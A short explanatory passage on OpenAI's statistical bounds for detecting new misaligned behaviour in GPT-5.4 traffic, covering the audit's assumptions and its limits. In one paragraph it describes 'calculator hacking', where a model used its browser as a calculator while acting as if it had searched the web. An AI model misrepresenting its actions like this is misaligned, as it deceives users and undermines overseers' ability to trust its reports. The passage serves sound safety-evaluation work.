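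Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its explanation of the limits of its alignment tests. It now warns in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also reported a null result with a stated bound in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in 0.00286% or more of ChatGPT traffic. An automated audit of about 700,000 responses after the model's release found none.

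The rule of three would give a much lower limit, about 0.0004%, but it requires the audit to notice even a single case. Williams and colleagues assumed only that the audit would notice any type of behaviour that appeared at least ten times. At the threshold rate, a behaviour should appear about 20 times in the sample and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten new types, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

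The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases. The main evidence for it comes from a retrospective test on one behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit of simulated conversations would have caught this before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call that limited evidence, and the behaviour was fairly common, occurring at about 12 times the threshold rate in GPT-5.4's traffic.

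The claim also covers only new types of misbehaviour, not the 20 categories the researchers already tracked. It excludes business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The bound is still far above the rates that matter for the worst failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.
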